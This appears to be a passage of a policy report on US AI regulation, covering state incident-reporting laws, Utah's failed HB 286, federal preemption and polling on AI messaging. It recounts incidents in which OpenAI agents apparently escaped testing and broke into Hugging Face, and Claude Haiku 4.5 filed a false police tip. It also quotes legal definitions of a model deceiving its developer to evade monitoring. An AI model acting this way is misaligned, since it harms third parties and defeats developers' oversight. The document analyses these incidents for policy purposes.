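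Anthropic's experience shows why companies fear official discretion. Hashim describes the company as the target of "a capricious executive branch", and thinks its draft reflects a wish to protect itself. A court hearing is a reasonable protection, but a model can do a lot of damage before one takes place. Congress could let the agency block a model immediately for, say, 30 days, and require the agency to give its safety reasons in writing. A judge would then have to weigh the harms of release and delay, and either extend the block or lift it. The law could also bar the agency from considering a developer's politics or the president's business interests.

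Companies could respond to a license by moving work abroad. Required approval before release could still apply to whatever they sell to Americans, as a token tax could, but required approval before training or internal use would not reach a foreign data center. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. He replies that no other industry sets its own limits according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against relying on voluntary promises, but it doesn't address competitors in other countries. The Sanders and Casar bill would direct the new department to seek an international ban, and Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

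### The chances of passage

In Congress, eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against overly burdensome rules, and most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

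Democrats will control Congress from January, which should bring hearings and perhaps a House vote. To pass a law, they will still need Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature. The July FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the stronger version, and the SAFE AI Act's only Republican backer is Maloy.

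Trump might accept a law that confirms powers his administration already uses. But a proper licensing law would also require published standards, reasons for each refusal and a right of appeal. The informal system lets officials block a model without any of these.

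## Can one disclosure rule cover harm to users and loss of control?

Disclosure laws do less than licensing would, but legislators have found them much easier to pass. Under such a law, a company can train and release what it likes, but it must tell the government when something goes seriously wrong. California, New York and Illinois already have disclosure laws for frontier developers. In principle, one law could require a report both when a chatbot harms a teenager and when a developer loses control of a model.

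### What the state laws require

All three states require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and they define it in nearly the same words. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), it means any of the following:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
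- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out such behavior.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone suffers harm. If a thief copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident.

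The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Members of the public can also report incidents, but officials don't have to review those reports.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
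| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | Same as New York |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Starting date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (audits from 2028) |
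| First yearly summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

New York's reporting rules are in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

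Officials in all three states can pass a report on to other parts of government, and the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to file one. In California and Illinois, a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must report too, but the penalty clauses don't cover it. The penalties are small even for the large developers they do cover, since a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes.

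The European Union has a broader rule. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Companies must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident can be one person's death or serious harm to their health, serious damage to property or the environment, or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets reporting deadlines of two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, including mental health. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million.

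The state laws leave out nearly everything the public complains about. An insurer doesn't have to report that it has replaced its claims handlers with a model, and a data center operator doesn't have to report that a neighbor's well has run dry. The laws don't clearly cover a child's death after months of conversation with a chatbot.

### The bill that added children

On February 3, 2026, Illinois state senator Mary Edly-Allen filed two bills. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) dealt only with catastrophic risk. SB 3261 would have used a wider definition that covered a "child safety incident" as well as a catastrophic one. Utah's HB 286 similarly combined child safety and catastrophic risk.

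SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, defines a child safety incident as a minor's death or bodily injury caused by chatbot behavior that would count as intentional or reckless if a person had done it. The company would have 15 days to tell the attorney general, the same deadline as for a critical safety incident. The duty would apply to chatbots with at least a million monthly users, from companies with at least $25 million in annual revenue.

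The bill was also stricter about frontier models. Their developers would have to report any theft or accidental release of model weights, and any loss of control that showed materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt.

The child safety half has serious drafting problems. It defines a child safety risk as one from a frontier developer's own model in a chatbot the developer operates, so a smaller firm's companion app would escape the reporting duty even with five million users. The trigger also requires a company to conclude that its product behaved recklessly toward a child who died, and few company lawyers would let it put that in writing. A better trigger would be a credible claim that the chatbot contributed to a death, and officials would judge the claim.

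The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation for a large frontier developer and $50,000 for a large chatbot provider. OpenAI is both, and the bill also doesn't specify which limit applies if it fails to report a child's death.

SB 3261 had seven co-sponsors by the end of February, including Republican Sue Rezin, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026). It went to a subcommittee on AI and social media, and Legilist's *SB 3261* lists no later action. In May, Edly-Allen used the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) to turn an existing bill into a law on catastrophic risk alone. Didech, the House sponsor of SB 315, had earlier introduced a House version of SB 3261. The narrower text was close to the laws in California and New York, which probably made it easier for companies to accept, but it left out the provisions on children and the stricter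 rules on stolen weights.

### Three incidents, four definitions

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force. California officials said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The agents got in by exploiting a security flaw, and no deaths or injuries were reported. Breaking out of a test environment could count as deceiving the developer, but only if the agents misled OpenAI rather than just getting past its barriers.

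The laws in New York and Illinois would not have helped even if they had been in force, because they define a reportable incident the same way California's does. New York's 72-hour deadline applies only to reportable incidents. The New York State Senate's original version of RAISE would probably have covered the break-in, since it required reports of incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". But Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The compromise kept the 72-hour deadline and adopted California's definition. California state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and stricter bill, instead of vetoing it.

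Also in July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). None of the state laws required a report, because the tip injured nobody and did not show a greater risk of catastrophe. Haiku is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, so it may fall below the compute threshold.

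A shorter deadline would not have fixed the delay, because every deadline in these laws starts when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. A company that takes two months to notice an incident still has its full 72 hours or 15 days to report it. The police needed a rule that required the company to monitor what its models did and warn whoever was affected. State data breach laws already require companies to notify the people whose information they lose.

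Adam Raine died before any of the state laws took effect, but his case is a useful test of them. OpenAI would probably not have had to report his death under SB 53, because one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe, and a chatbot that says harmful things in an ordinary conversation has not clearly escaped its developer's control. Under SB 3261, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report the death if the chatbot's conduct met the test of recklessness. For a similar death in Europe, the company would have ten days under the code of practice, starting when it learned that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model contributed would be enough to require a report.

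| Rule | Break-in at Hugging Face | False police tip | Teenager's death after using a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, final RAISE Act and SB 315 | No, by California's reading | No | Probably not |
| Original RAISE text | Probably, within 72 hours | Probably not | Probably not |
| SB 3261 | Probably, within 15 days | Probably not | Within 15 days, if the conduct was reckless |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Perhaps, within 5 days | No | Within 10 days, if it happened in Europe |

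The EU's AI Act may not cover the break-in, because it generally excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market. Still, the EU already has a single rule that can cover both a teenager's death and a major security breach, and no American state does.

### Reporting lost jobs

Job losses would need a separate report, because the employer knows about them and the developer usually doesn't. Representative Sara Jacobs has co-introduced a bill that would make large employers and federal agencies disclose AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, according to Allwork.Space's *U.S. Lawmakers Propose An AI Tax That Automatically Rises With Unemployment* (2026). The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require quarterly reports on layoffs and on jobs that employers leave unfilled because of AI. The monthly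 count of announced layoffs doesn't include those unfilled jobs.

The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, from two Republican and two Democratic senators, would rely more on government statistics. It would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor, improve forecasts of which occupations automation will affect, and study a rapid retraining program. All of these bills were still proposals in September 2026.

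Like the monthly count, these reports would depend on employers' own explanations. A company that wants to impress investors may exaggerate AI's role, while one that fears bad publicity may blame weak sales. New York added a question about AI and automation to its mandatory layoff notices in March 2025, and according to early press reports, no company had answered yes. Asking for figures would work better. An insurer, for example, could report how many claims its staff and a model each handled last year, and how many claims handlers it employed at each reporting date.

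A layoff report could occasionally help a safety agency too. If a frontier developer stopped hiring research engineers because its models did their work, that would be early evidence of automated AI research. But most reports would come from insurers, shops and banks, and would contain nothing about dangerous models.

### Keeping urgent reports visible

A broader reporting rule is more likely to overload the regulator. Suppose ten million older teenagers use a chatbot. In the United States, roughly 10 in every 100,000 people of that age die by suicide each year, so about 1,000 of these users would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect. If the company heard about one in ten of those deaths and had to report them all, officials would receive 100 reports a year from that company alone. Each would deserve careful attention, so a small office might take weeks to reach a report about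 stolen model weights.

Separate offices would prevent this. Companies could file everything through one website. Reports about children would go to investigators who understand mental health and consumer law, and reports about frontier models would go to experts in cybersecurity and biology. Both offices should be able to search all the reports. For example, if a model had learned to hide its behavior from a parental monitoring tool, the frontier office would want to know whether it could also hide it from its developer.

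Fees on companies could pay for both offices. SB 315 makes large frontier developers share the state's cost of administering the law, and New York's law has a similar charge, according to BillTrack50. A legislature that also required child safety reports could charge large chatbot companies for the second office.

Minor problems don't need the same urgency. Companies could summarize them every three months, as the state laws already require for assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. That would show officials a pattern, such as agents repeatedly getting onto the internet, without an urgent report for each case.

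### Near misses and secrecy

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Dulles airport outside Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines. The government then created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. United's near miss would not have been reportable under definitions like those in the state AI laws, because nobody was hurt.

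People report more when they don't expect punishment. In 2001, Denmark passed a law that let aviation staff report mistakes confidentially and without penalty. The air traffic control agency received 980 reports in the following year, up from 15, according to Peter Nørbjerg's *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003). Reports of aircraft flying too close together roughly tripled. These figures are good evidence that the law increased reporting, though they don't prove that flying became safer.

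All three state AI laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, but they don't protect the companies that file them from penalties. California's legislators reasoned that publishing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is sensible while other companies still have the same security flaw, but it is a poor reason to keep a report secret for years.

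The yearly summaries won't tell the public much. They must be anonymized and aggregated, which is hard when only five to eight companies have the heaviest duties. If a state received one report in a year, officials could hardly describe it without identifying the company. Illinois's first summary isn't due until 2029, and it goes to legislators and the governor.

A parent choosing a chatbot has a stronger claim to know about harm to children than to know how someone broke into a data center. One rule could still cover both kinds of incident. The company would file a confidential report immediately, and the agency would publish an account after, say, 90 days, leaving out the child's identity and any detail that would help an attacker. The agency could extend the delay only if it gave a written reason.

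### Who checks whether a company stays silent?

The developer decides whether an incident meets the definition, so someone else needs a way to find the incidents it leaves out. Of the three states, only Illinois requires yearly independent audits. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, can't have a financial interest in the developer, and must explain any serious departure from the rules. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

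The Illinois General Assembly required an audit of compliance with the law's section on safety plans, but not its section on incident reporting. An auditor would check whether the developer followed its own procedure for identifying incidents, but might not have to check whether it reported every one. The law sets a stricter standard for federal rules that could replace it, which must also require audits of incident reporting.

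Employees may find out about a problem much sooner than an auditor. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to retaliate against staff who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must let these employees report anonymously inside the company and must update them monthly on the investigation. In California, once an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out.

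These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A designer who learned that a chatbot was encouraging teenagers to hurt themselves would have to rely on general whistleblower law. SB 3261 would have required large frontier developers to accept anonymous reports from any employee about any substantial danger to public health or safety. The Illinois law also has a mistake that could discourage employees from reporting. It exempts employees' reports made under Section 30 from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Other exemptions may protect those reports, but employees might need a lawyer to find out, and they shouldn't have to.

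### Cheap to pass, weak alone

Legislators can support disclosure without raising a tax, blocking construction or banning a product. SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe what they do. It sets no particular safety standard, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*. SB 315 and RAISE both passed despite the Trump administration's opposition to state AI rules. Hochul signed RAISE a week after the president issued an order against such laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

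Some companies come to favor these laws. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to add a duty to monitor models during training and evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Such a duty would fill the gap that the false police tip revealed, but it would be expensive. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and one expert suggested that the rule could help the company by holding back competitors with less money. A stronger disclosure law may therefore be harder to pass than the existing ones.

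A disclosure rule does not by itself give regulators the power to act on a report. If the Hugging Face break-in had met California's definition of a reportable incident, OpenAI would have sent the Office of Emergency Services a short statement. The office could have forwarded it to the governor, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand more details, disconnect the agents or postpone the next test. Attorney General Rob Bonta had to use an investigative subpoena to learn more, Duball reported in October in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. California later sued, alleging that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). OpenAI says it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an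 independent one and notified the organizations affected.

Workers would gain even less from a report alone. If an insurer told the Labor Department that it had replaced 300 claims handlers with AI, Congress would have better evidence for a jobs program, but the program would help those 300 people only if someone funded it.

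## What happens when one law packages child protection with frontier safety?

The three state disclosure laws passed without any duty to report harm to children. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and a former Google employee, tried to pass HB 286, a bill that covered both child protection and catastrophic risk. A committee approved it unanimously, but it never got a vote in the full House. A package can also trade one goal for the other, as when Congress offers protection for children in exchange for overriding state safety laws.

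### What HB 286 would have required

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (HB 286, 2026) would have applied mainly to large frontier developers, defined by nearly the same revenue and compute thresholds as in California's SB 53. These companies would have had to publish two plans and follow them.

The public safety plan would explain how the company decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and how it reduces that risk. It would also cover the security of unreleased model weights and the dangers of using models inside the company. The child protection plan would explain how the company assesses and reduces the risk that its chatbot seriously harms a minor. Only companies whose chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors would have needed a child protection plan. A chatbot running on an older or smaller model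 could still count, but a small firm's companion app would have been exempt, as under the Illinois package, SB 3261.

Companies would have had 15 days to report two kinds of incident to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy:

- A child safety incident was one in which a chatbot treated a minor in a way that, in a person, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress.
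- A critical safety incident included any theft or accidental release of a frontier model's weights, catastrophic harm, and a loss of control that either injured someone or showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

Utah's HB 286 covered emotional distress, whereas SB 3261 covered only death and bodily injury. HB 286 also went further than California's law on loss of control. It would have taken effect on May 6, 2026, so OpenAI would probably have had to tell Utah about the July break-in at Hugging Face.

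The attorney general could have sued for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The bill would also have protected any employee of a frontier developer who reported a serious danger to the public or to a minor. An employee punished for such a report could have won reinstatement and double back pay.

### From a unanimous vote to no vote

The Secure AI Project, a San Francisco advocacy group, helped shape the bill, according to TechBuzz News (2026). Deseret News (2026) reported in January that the group and its ally Encode paid for a poll in which more than 90% of Utah voters supported every part of the bill. On January 27, a Utah House committee voted 8 to 0 in favor, with two members absent (Utah House of Representatives, 2026).

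When the bill reached the House floor, Fiefia told the story of a teenager named Adam, apparently Adam Raine, who he said had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. Fiefia said the developer had ignored its own safety procedures to release the chatbot before a competitor's, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*. The story supported both halves of the bill, because a company that skips safety checks to beat a competitor could endanger far more people than just its youngest users. But Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, which in Utah means to postpone it.

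On February 12 the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the measure "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and gave no reasons. UPR puts the memo a few days before the floor debate, but PRIA's timeline of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), shows that the House circled the bill on February 5, a week before the memo. The White House may still have applied private pressure before the bill was circled. Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* reports that officials had spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, without suggesting changes that would satisfy them.

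Nine parents whose children had died or been harmed after using AI-driven platforms asked Utah's leaders to reconsider. Deseret News' *Trump White House pressures Utah lawmakers to back off AI transparency law* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Schultz said the bill would probably not get a vote because it "went well beyond protecting kids". The House sent it back to the Rules Committee on March 3 and shelved it three days later. The bill never reached the Senate, although Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says it died there.

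### Why did it fail?

The package may have been popular, but not popular enough to pass. The bill's supporters paid for the poll that produced the 90% figure, and agreeing with a proposal in a survey is easy. In a separate survey by the Sutherland Institute, a Utah think tank, 87% of voters wanted some or heavy regulation of AI businesses. But 80% thought monitoring a child's use of AI was mainly the parents' job, and only 3% said it was the state's. A legislator could reasonably have concluded that few voters would punish the House for shelving the bill.

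Fiefia defied the White House and still beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary in June, with 69.5% of the vote, although voters may have had many reasons unrelated to AI. In September Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, asked Congress for whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports (Gehrke 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*). HB 286 would have provided both in Utah.

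The frontier half of the bill better explains what the legislature's leaders did. In January, before the memo, Cullimore said the Senate would probably support a separate chatbot bill from Fiefia, but he worried that HB 286 would influence how companies create future models. Schultz objected to states writing rules on national security (Cabrera 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*). Neither objected to the child protection plan. The packaging may even have hurt the bill, because Schultz could argue that it was promoted as child protection but was really about something else.

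The White House might also have stopped either half by itself. The memo did not distinguish between them, and Pluribus News' *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure* reports that an AI bill of rights in Florida ran into trouble too. Fiefia's chatbot bill, HB 438, partly tests this idea. It would have required companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services and to remind minors regularly that they were talking to a machine. The House passed it 68 to 1 on February 20, eight days after the memo, so House Republicans evidently did not think the White House had ruled out every AI bill.

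But the Senate rejected HB 438 by 15 votes to 12 on March 5, according to PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) shows that Cullimore, the bill's Senate sponsor, had proposed the final version. Legislators had already softened the bill. Cabrera described hourly reminders for minors in February, but the last version had one every three hours, according to the Better Utah Institute. Citizen Portal's automated summary of the debate says opponents feared that the definition of a companion chatbot would include tools for education and mental health.

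The frontier provisions probably kept HB 286 from getting a vote in the House, and the White House probably made it easier for leaders to drop the bill. Removing those provisions might not have saved the rest, since a bill that dealt only with children failed in the same session despite the majority leader's support.

### Other states

Illinois offers the closest comparison, because its legislature considered a combined bill and a separate frontier safety bill in the same year. The combined bill, SB 3261, stalled, while SB 315, which covers only catastrophic risk, became law. California addressed the two issues in separate laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and, two weeks later, SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to remind known minors every three hours that they are talking to AI. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) describes a wider shift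 among states toward narrower bills after governors vetoed or derailed more ambitious ones.

| Type of bill | Passed | Failed or stalled |
|---|---|---|
| Children and catastrophic risk together | None of these examples | Utah HB 286, Illinois SB 3261 |
| Catastrophic risk alone | California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | None of these examples |
| Companion chatbots alone | California SB 243 | Utah HB 438 |

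The table suggests that separate bills do better, but the examples are too few and too different to prove it. Democrats control all three states that passed frontier laws, while HB 286 needed Republican votes against the wishes of a Republican White House. The table also leaves out many bills that attracted less attention. Most bills fail anyway. If 80% of bills failed, two bills chosen at random would both fail 64% of the time, even if packaging made no difference.

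One case is enough, though, to show that legislative leaders can stop a popular frontier bill that includes child protection. Grieving parents supported HB 286, a committee approved it unanimously, and it polled strongly, but House leaders shelved it without a recorded vote on the bill itself.

### Trading child protection for preemption

Congress could also package child protection with preemption of state frontier safety laws, meaning that federal law would override them. For example, one law could require age checks and crisis referrals for chatbots and cancel the audits of frontier developers that Illinois will require from 2028. A senator who voted no to save the audits would then have to justify to parents a vote against protections for their children.

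President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, helped set up such a bargain. It directed his advisers to draft a law that would preempt state AI laws conflicting with the administration's policy. The order barred their proposal from preempting otherwise lawful state laws on two of the main popular grievances, child safety and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting rules), but made no such exception for state laws on catastrophic risk. The White House's March 2026 framework followed the same pattern.

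The exception is also narrower than many of its supporters believed. It limits only what the president's advisers may propose to Congress. Other parts of the order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Neither part exempts child safety laws. Supporters of HB 286 accused the White House in a Deseret News opinion article of breaking its promise, since David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had also said the new powers would not be used against child safety rules. Their complaint about what Sacks said is fair, but the order's text is much narrower than his statement. The law firm Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* similarly notes that the order does not exempt every state law that invokes child safety.

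A package such as HB 286 is especially vulnerable to federal opposition, because the administration can oppose the whole bill over its frontier safety provisions. The memo had no legal force, so Utah's legislators could have ignored it, at the risk of a lawsuit or lost funding.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, signed a letter against it, warning that technology companies would use the provision to get state measures struck down in court. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but kept state rules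 that protect minors, according to Broadband Breakfast. If Utah had passed HB 286, the act could have voided most of the Utah law's frontier half and left much of the child protection half in place.

The Senate draft reported in September would have preempted some state laws in return for federal rules on catastrophic risk. Rozen (2026) reports in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that developers would have had a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of unsafe models, and companies could have challenged its decisions in federal court. States would have lost the power to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar but had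 not settled how much power the government would get.

Trading state disclosure laws for a federal power to block frontier models could be good for safety, since no state can block a model under its disclosure law. It would be a bad trade if the federal power proved hard to use, or if an administration chose not to use it. If Congress overrode state laws immediately but federal rules came 18 months later, as most of the SAFE AI Act's would, developers would be subject to neither in the meantime.

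Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September. Child safety had already competed with the frontier bill for the committee's time. Stan notes that Cruz canceled a committee session planned before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on legislation for children.

Many advocacy groups reject this kind of exchange. In a September letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), groups including Common Sense Media and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund urged Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The main frontier bills of December 2026 are closer to what these groups asked for. The SAFE AI Act draft and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place. But Anthropic's leaked draft would override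 some of them.

### Drafting a package that protects both halves

HB 286 had a severability clause, which would have kept the rest of the law in force if a court struck down one part. Either half could have faced a legal challenge. Federal preemption was the obvious threat to the frontier half, while the child protection half was more likely to face a free speech lawsuit. Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank, argued that Fiefia's bills could raise First Amendment problems by controlling what information people get from AI.

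Severability works best when each half of a law has its own definitions, duties and penalties, because a court can then more easily remove one half without damaging the other. HB 286 put its child protection and frontier safety plans in separate sections, but one ban on misleading statements covered both kinds of risk, and both halves shared a penalty clause.

The child protection and frontier safety rules should not share a threshold either. Compute is a reasonable test for frontier safety, but a chatbot's danger to children depends more on how many of them use it and how it treats them. Lowering HB 286's revenue limit from $500 million to $25 million to reach smaller chatbot companies would also have put Utah's heaviest frontier duties on new developers, and it still would have missed companion apps whose makers had never trained a frontier model. A better package would apply the child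 protection rules to any chatbot with enough underage users, whoever trained the model.

Separate enforcement would stop one half of the law from taking resources from the other. HB 286 sent both kinds of report to one office and put the penalties into an account for the attorney general's AI enforcement. Cases about children would probably be more common and easier to explain to a jury, so an attorney general who needed the money would have reason to concentrate on them. Utah could have given the child protection rules to its Division of Consumer Protection, as HB 438 did, and guaranteed a budget for frontier investigators.

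Any federal preemption clause should preserve stronger state laws on both child protection and frontier safety. If Congress overrides state frontier safety laws anyway, it should at least wait until the federal replacements are in force.

Legislators could still drop the frontier safety provisions before the final vote and pass only the popular child protections. They could prevent this by writing two bills that each take effect only if the other does, but then a governor who vetoed the frontier bill would also block the protections for children.

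## Do combined measures win more support?

Utah's HB 286 failed even though it polled well. Polls measure how many people agree with a bill, but a legislator facing reelection also wants to know how many would change their vote over it. Combining frontier safety with child protection or help for workers might increase the number who would, but each part would also face the other's opponents.

### What voters say about particular measures

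Safety is easy to support when a question mentions no downside. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, asked "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Safety beat innovation by 76% to 12%, and by 73% to 18% among Republicans. The published results name no sponsor, so readers can't tell whether the sponsor had a stake in the answer. In an October 2025 Gallup poll that did mention a downside, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development (cited in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*).

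Fewer people say outright that AI is moving too fast. In the AP-NORC poll, sponsored by a news agency and a research organization with no obvious stake, 64% said so and 27% thought the pace was about right. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll in which only half of voters said "too fast". *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) covers a study in which more than half opposed companies building superintelligent AI. These answers don't show support for any particular law. Nearly half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll also considered competing with China highly important, according to Ortutay and Sanders, and some of them might oppose a pause that China didn't join.

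Two of the most lopsided results, 86% support for a guaranteed shutdown capability and more than 90% support for HB 286, came from polls by groups that want stricter AI rules. Because sponsors choose which questions to ask, the results could be skewed even if respondents answered honestly.

Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports a poll in which 81% of voters thought it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for "AI regulation and job protection". Voters who care about only one of the two could still give that answer, so the result doesn't show whether combining them adds support. A pollster could test this by asking one random group about regulation, another about job protection and a third about both.

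Voters' wider priorities favor the economic half of a combined measure. Blue Rose Research (2026), a firm that works mainly for Democrats, asked which changes people would most like to see in America. Basic economic needs, such as cheaper groceries and better health care funding, beat changes to "the kind of country America is" by 65% to 27%. The gap was wider among Trump voters.

Data centers were also on the ballot in November 2026, and voters rejected them in 40 of 41 measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Krueger (2026) argues in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that voters want a pause on AI itself. Krueger, an AI researcher who wants to stop AI by targeting chips, has a stake in that interpretation. The measures were about data centers, and a person can vote against a noisy building while using a chatbot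 every day.

### Which messages move people

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which warnings about AI would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. It used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (AI wiping out humanity). In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each picked the most and least persuasive of four random messages in each of 15 rounds, so each person saw each message about three times.

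Messages about jobs did best on average. The three messages about children also did well and scored similarly, which suggests that the theme works however an advocate words it. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most respondent groups. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The state frontier laws list these weapons first in their definitions of catastrophic risk, so an advocate can campaign for those laws without mentioning extinction.

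This kind of test can only rank messages, so even the one that comes last might persuade most people. Nobody in the study was asked to sign a real petition. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected the worry to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The test also took place nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so loss of control may seem less abstract now. The team came from groups that campaign on AI or advise campaigns, and its paper recommends the strategy that the results support.

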